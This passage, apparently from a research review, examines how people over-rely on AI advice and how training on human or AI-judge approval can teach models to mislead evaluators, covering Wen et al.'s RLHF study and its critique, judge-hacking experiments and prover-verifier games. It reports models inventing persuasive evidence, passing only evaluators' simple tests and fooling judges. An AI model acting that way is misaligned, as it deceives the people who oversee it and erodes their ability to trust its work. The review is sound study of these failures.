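| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. They apparently also followed about 5 points fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, and because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, overall accuracy hardly changed. Still, the drop was about three times as large for wrong suggestions as for correct ones, which suggests that people became more discerning and not just more suspicious. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion (75%), and when the AI was wrong, they did much worse than people who had no AI.

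The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show whether a click works as well as a 30-second wait.

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this tradeoff is mixed. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult, and they were not significantly less willing to use them again. The main evidence is that people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But this correlation doesn't prove that a design must be unpleasant to be effective, because someone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

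Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the first group's rate of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. The second group's rise, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between the groups. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for a widening gap is weak. Only the first group trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

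### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could request the AI's verdict and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They tended to follow the verdicts they requested, but didn't benefit from the correct ones they never saw. Overall, accuracy was about the same as when the verdict appeared automatically.

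Making people ask for AI advice can't encourage independent thought if they ask every time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure film details, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and chose an AI that almost always got them wrong. People who could request its advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. They declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 32% for people without AI. In a separate experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 1% and 35%, so making people ask for it seems to have made little difference.

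In another of the face-matching experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The paper's percentages imply that they switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they were good at judging when to switch. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% when the verdict appeared immediately, but this difference was not significant.

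The design doesn't warn people who make the same mistake as the AI. As a result, people's final answers matched about 38% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 28% when they saw every verdict at once. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. In this experiment, however, people's final answers let through more of the AI's mistakes and rejected fewer of its correct verdicts.

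### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing any advice, and tested whether changing the advice helped. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

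One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with improbable words highlighted. The fourth group's advice either argued for an answer without stating it or left out the last step of the jar calculation. The table covers logic questions where people's first answer differed from the advice, and d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates.

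| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the right advice. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = 0.04), and it did not do so for the jars. The researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

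The jar experiment shows more clearly why less overreliance need not mean better judgment. With plain advice, people moved their estimate towards the AI's in 91% of cases where this would help and 85% where it wouldn't. When they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. They used the advice less, perhaps because finishing the calculation didn't seem worth the effort, but were no better at telling when it would help (d′ was about 0.3 in both conditions). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

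Across all four groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% afterwards, still below the 50% that people would have scored by copying it. People's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

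### Delaying the reasoning instead of the answer

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied when people saw the reasoning behind an answer. Its 68 participants each judged six answers to factual questions. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or when people clicked a button. It was either sound or flawed, and it ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither.

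When the reasoning appeared made no significant difference to how often people accepted the answers. They accepted 89% when it appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a delay and 88% when it was available on request. Stated confidence mattered more. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

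The experiment had only about 23 people in each timing group, so it could have missed a useful effect. It also doesn't measure overreliance, because the researchers changed the reasoning without making the answer wrong. In their example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that Miami is not on the West Coast, so someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have been wrong.

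### Pay, feedback and training

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to think without forcing them to wait. In three of the film experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When advice was available on request and the screen repeated these terms at every question, pay raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%, still below the roughly 27% that people got right without AI. The AI was almost always wrong, so paid participants could have improved just by distrusting everything it told them.

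In the third experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes right. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they used the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 with pay and feedback and 0.3 without, a larger improvement than most displays have achieved.

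The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback was responsible. It also probably exaggerates how much better people became at judging AI, because they also got better at the puzzles themselves. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of them answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of the others. Someone who has just fallen for one trick question will look for a trick in the next. The man with high blood pressure would have no such lesson, because damage to his kidneys might not show for weeks.

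Feedback can also make people less careful. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. Participants relied on the AI more after it had repeatedly given correct advice.

There is less evidence on training. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Those studies weren't about AI advice. In the coding experiment described earlier, programmers found more silent defects after learning how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that gain, as it probably did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study.

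### Whether the effects last

Nobody has shown that these effects last in routine use. Participants spent about 15 minutes on average in the meal experiment and under 10 in the one with logic questions and jars, and neither experiment followed up with them later. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Anthropic's testers became less likely to reject dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that an approval step can lose its effect within hours. People who are required to answer first could likewise start typing anything to reach the AI's answer.

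Experience with a good AI may make this worse. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a trial registered for summer 2026, was designed to test whether helpful advice on two cases makes people more likely to follow misleading advice on a third.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If the kidney specialist had to wait only for the four answers the AI was least sure about, she would lose 2 minutes instead of 20. But she would give no extra thought to the wrong answers that the AI had rated as likely to be right.

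## Length, polish and training on human judgments

Evaluators also react to the style of an answer. A long answer with headings and a confident tone looks more thorough than two plain sentences, whether or not it is more accurate. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, so a model can learn to use the style people prefer in everything it writes.

### What evaluators reward besides accuracy

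*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering to the user's opinion. It also cites a model that other researchers trained on a score learned from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. That model produced longer answers of lower quality. These findings fit the results described earlier that people put more faith in longer explanations and in statements that are easier to read.

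Apparent completeness is harder to measure. An answer about a painkiller with headings for dose, side effects and interactions can seem complete to a reader who doesn't know that it should also mention the kidneys. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several unnamed chatbots over three rounds. The raters often didn't distinguish between criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. But the researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

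Style also affects public rankings of models. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two models and pick the better one. A common way to turn such votes into a ranking is to give each model a strength s, chosen so that the strengths predict the votes as well as possible. A ranking can adjust for style by adding a term for it:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−[s_A − s_B + k(l_A − l_B)])

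Here l is the length of each answer and k is the estimated effect of length on votes. Chatbot Arena has published rankings adjusted in this way for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a difference in strength of about 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the adjusted difference is 0.11, and A would win only about 53% of votes between answers of equal length. The adjustment may overcorrect by penalising A for length that held useful information. It may also undercorrect, because it leaves out features that are hard to count, such as an assertive tone.

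### How a small preference grows in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train a model on people's judgments. Asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

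Suppose a chatbot writes two answers for the man with high blood pressure. One is short and tells him to ask a pharmacist first because the painkiller could strain his kidneys. The other is polished, with headings and a confident tone, but assumes that his kidneys are healthy. A rater notices this assumption 10% of the time and then always picks the short answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the polished answer 60% of the time. The polished answer therefore wins 90% × 60% = 54% of comparisons, even though every rater who notices the assumption rejects that answer.

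In general, if raters notice the error with probability e and otherwise prefer the polished answer with probability q, the wrong answer wins most comparisons whenever

(1 − e)q > ½.

With q = 60%, raters would have to notice the error at least one time in six to prevent this.

Training can turn this narrow win into near certainty. A reward model that reproduced these votes would score the polished answer higher by log(54/46), or about 0.16. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the mix of answers that earns the most reward has

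final odds = original odds × e^(difference in score / β).

If the model originally wrote the two answers equally often and β is 0.05, training on a 54% preference for the polished answer would lead it to write that answer about 96% of the time. Real training only approximates this result.

By the same arithmetic, a modest aid could have a large effect. If an aid raised the chance of noticing the assumption from 10% to 25%, the polished answer would win only 45% of comparisons, and training would reduce its share to about 2%. But the aid would have to expose errors, because one that made both answers look more credible would leave the preference for polish in place.

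A reward model can also learn to favor polish more easily than accuracy. It can learn that people like headings from comparisons on any subject, but it needs some medical knowledge to learn that the answer in the example is wrong.

### Wen et al. and the dispute over their experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

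The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and gave them three minutes to judge each argument, with the story available. They also hired 10 students with programming experience and gave them ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
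| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. They tried at least as hard as before, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly more time on the programs.

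The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

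Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). On the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples, as judged by GPT-4o, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

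Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of their other changes must therefore have mattered too, so their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original effect is too strong. They also tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

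Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten texts this way, and said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes. The second point has some merit, since people often rate answers they haven't checked. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

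The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward that can't detect errors, but they provide little evidence of how much ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

### The same pattern with AI judges

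More recent experiments have reproduced the pattern with AI judges, which are cheaper to study than people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a fixed AI judge accepted their solutions. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

In one case, the share of the model's solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the judge was probably the reason it had not improved. With the smaller model, even rewarding correct answers made no detectable difference, so its lack of progress is not good evidence against the judges.

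The mistakes the judges missed were often ordinary ones in fluent text. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. Within each family of models, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but none of them prevented the problem.

Using several judges may not help either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training in which a solution had to satisfy three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy did not change. A judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the three training judges.

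In a smaller check, a judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. Like the designs that ask people to answer first, this method depends on a judge that can solve the problem itself.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Instead of rewarding whatever people approve, developers can reward a model for correct solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a large model, called the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The method needs problems with known answers and repeats these steps:

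1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They tell the prover to be helpful and reward it for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. They also tell the prover to be "sneaky" and reward it for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The sneaky solutions keep the verifier from rewarding polish alone. One problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from an early round correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. Once the verifier's training data includes such mistakes, the verifier is less likely to accept them, so the prover has to produce subtler ones.

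Kirchner and colleagues also tested the helpful solutions on people. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgments in all. The solutions were balanced between correct and incorrect, so nobody could score well by accepting everything.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions much harder to judge. They grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models. When the prover was trained with the verifier, it solved more problems than before training, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before training.

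With this training, the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not get better at resisting "sneaky" solutions, the convincing wrong ones that the method also trains the prover to write on request. In a pilot with ten people, these solutions became harder to catch over successive rounds, but the participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may simply have grown tired.

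Like the earlier experiments on school maths, this one can't show whether the method helps someone who doesn't know enough to judge a step. The small verifier is also just a stand-in for a person, and training will remove only the kinds of mistake that the verifier learns to catch.

### Later work on checkable answers

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solutions so that a small verifier can check them. On school maths, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original method scored 22.3%. That version scored far below Kirchner's own model, and Kim and Lee suggest this may be because it could not reason before writing its solution. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit of separating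 the two jobs.

The translated solutions were not tested on people. A translation is also a post-hoc explanation, so it may not reflect how the solver reached its answer.

Another variant replaces the trained verifier with fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method in which a hand-specified verifier questions the model about each answer. No model should be able to get a wrong answer past this verifier, although a model may still fail to get a right one accepted. The method works only where someone can write the rules of a valid check in advance.

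In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether small models could reach the right answer when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning trace. Among 12 open models, the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how useful its reasoning was to the small models.

Roytburg and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's accuracy and how useful its reasoning traces were to weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the third-highest accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that traces from the highest-performing models rank lowest. The scores of publicly available reward models also did not track usefulness to weaker models, so training on those scores would do little to encourage reasoning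 that others can follow. All the readers in this study were small models, and people may find different traces useful.

### Why an aid may stop working after training

Most of the aids in earlier sections were tested on fixed outputs. Jain and colleagues, for example, showed people quotations next to sentences that Gemini had already written, so the participants' judgments could not affect how Gemini wrote. If a developer trained a model on such judgments, the training would reward the model for avoiding errors that quotations expose, but not for avoiding other errors.

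Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a misquotation and another 100 omit an important fact. With an aid, people catch 80% of the misquotations but only 10% of the omissions. The table shows two possible results of training the model on their judgments.

| | Misquotations | Omissions | Wrong answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 110 | 55% |
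| Training removes misquotations | 10 | 100 | 92 | 84% |
| Training also adds omissions | 10 | 150 | 137 | 86% |

The first model is safer than the original because people accept fewer wrong answers in total, while the second is more dangerous. Yet the aid seems to have become much worse in both cases, because people now accept about 85% of wrong answers. Researchers could hardly distinguish the two models from that share alone. Wen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing how often people accepted wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

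Training could also change the AI that writes the aid. If a developer rewards a critic whenever people agree with its objections, the critic can get more reward by inventing persuasive flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites an experiment with an AI judge in which the model's answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. In the paper's own experiments, however, training with debate helped keep the judge from being fooled. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how training rewards each side, though these results come from AI judges rather than people.

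To test an aid properly, researchers could train several copies of one model on tasks with known answers, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| People without the aid | How far ordinary feedback rewards persuasion |
| People with the aid, written by a fixed AI | Whether the model learns to avoid the aid's strengths |
| People with the aid, written by an AI trained on the same judgments | Whether the aid itself becomes misleading |
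| Known correct answers | How much the model could have improved |

New evaluators would then judge the outputs of every copy, with and without the aid. The researchers would need to measure each copy's accuracy, how well people told its right answers from its wrong ones, and how many wrong answers people accepted in total. If the aid helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the original model's outputs but not in the second copy's, training would have made the aid ineffective. If the second copy was also more accurate than the first, the aid might still have been worth using during training.

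None of the experiments in this section made this comparison with people. It would be expensive, because reward models need many human judgments and each copy needs its own. The amount of training would also matter, since an aid could work early in training and fail later. In Wang's experiments, the models took about 14 to 17 training steps to fool the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to a set degree, and about 45 to 50 to fool the largest. A study that stopped after 30 steps would have made the largest judge look much safer than it was.
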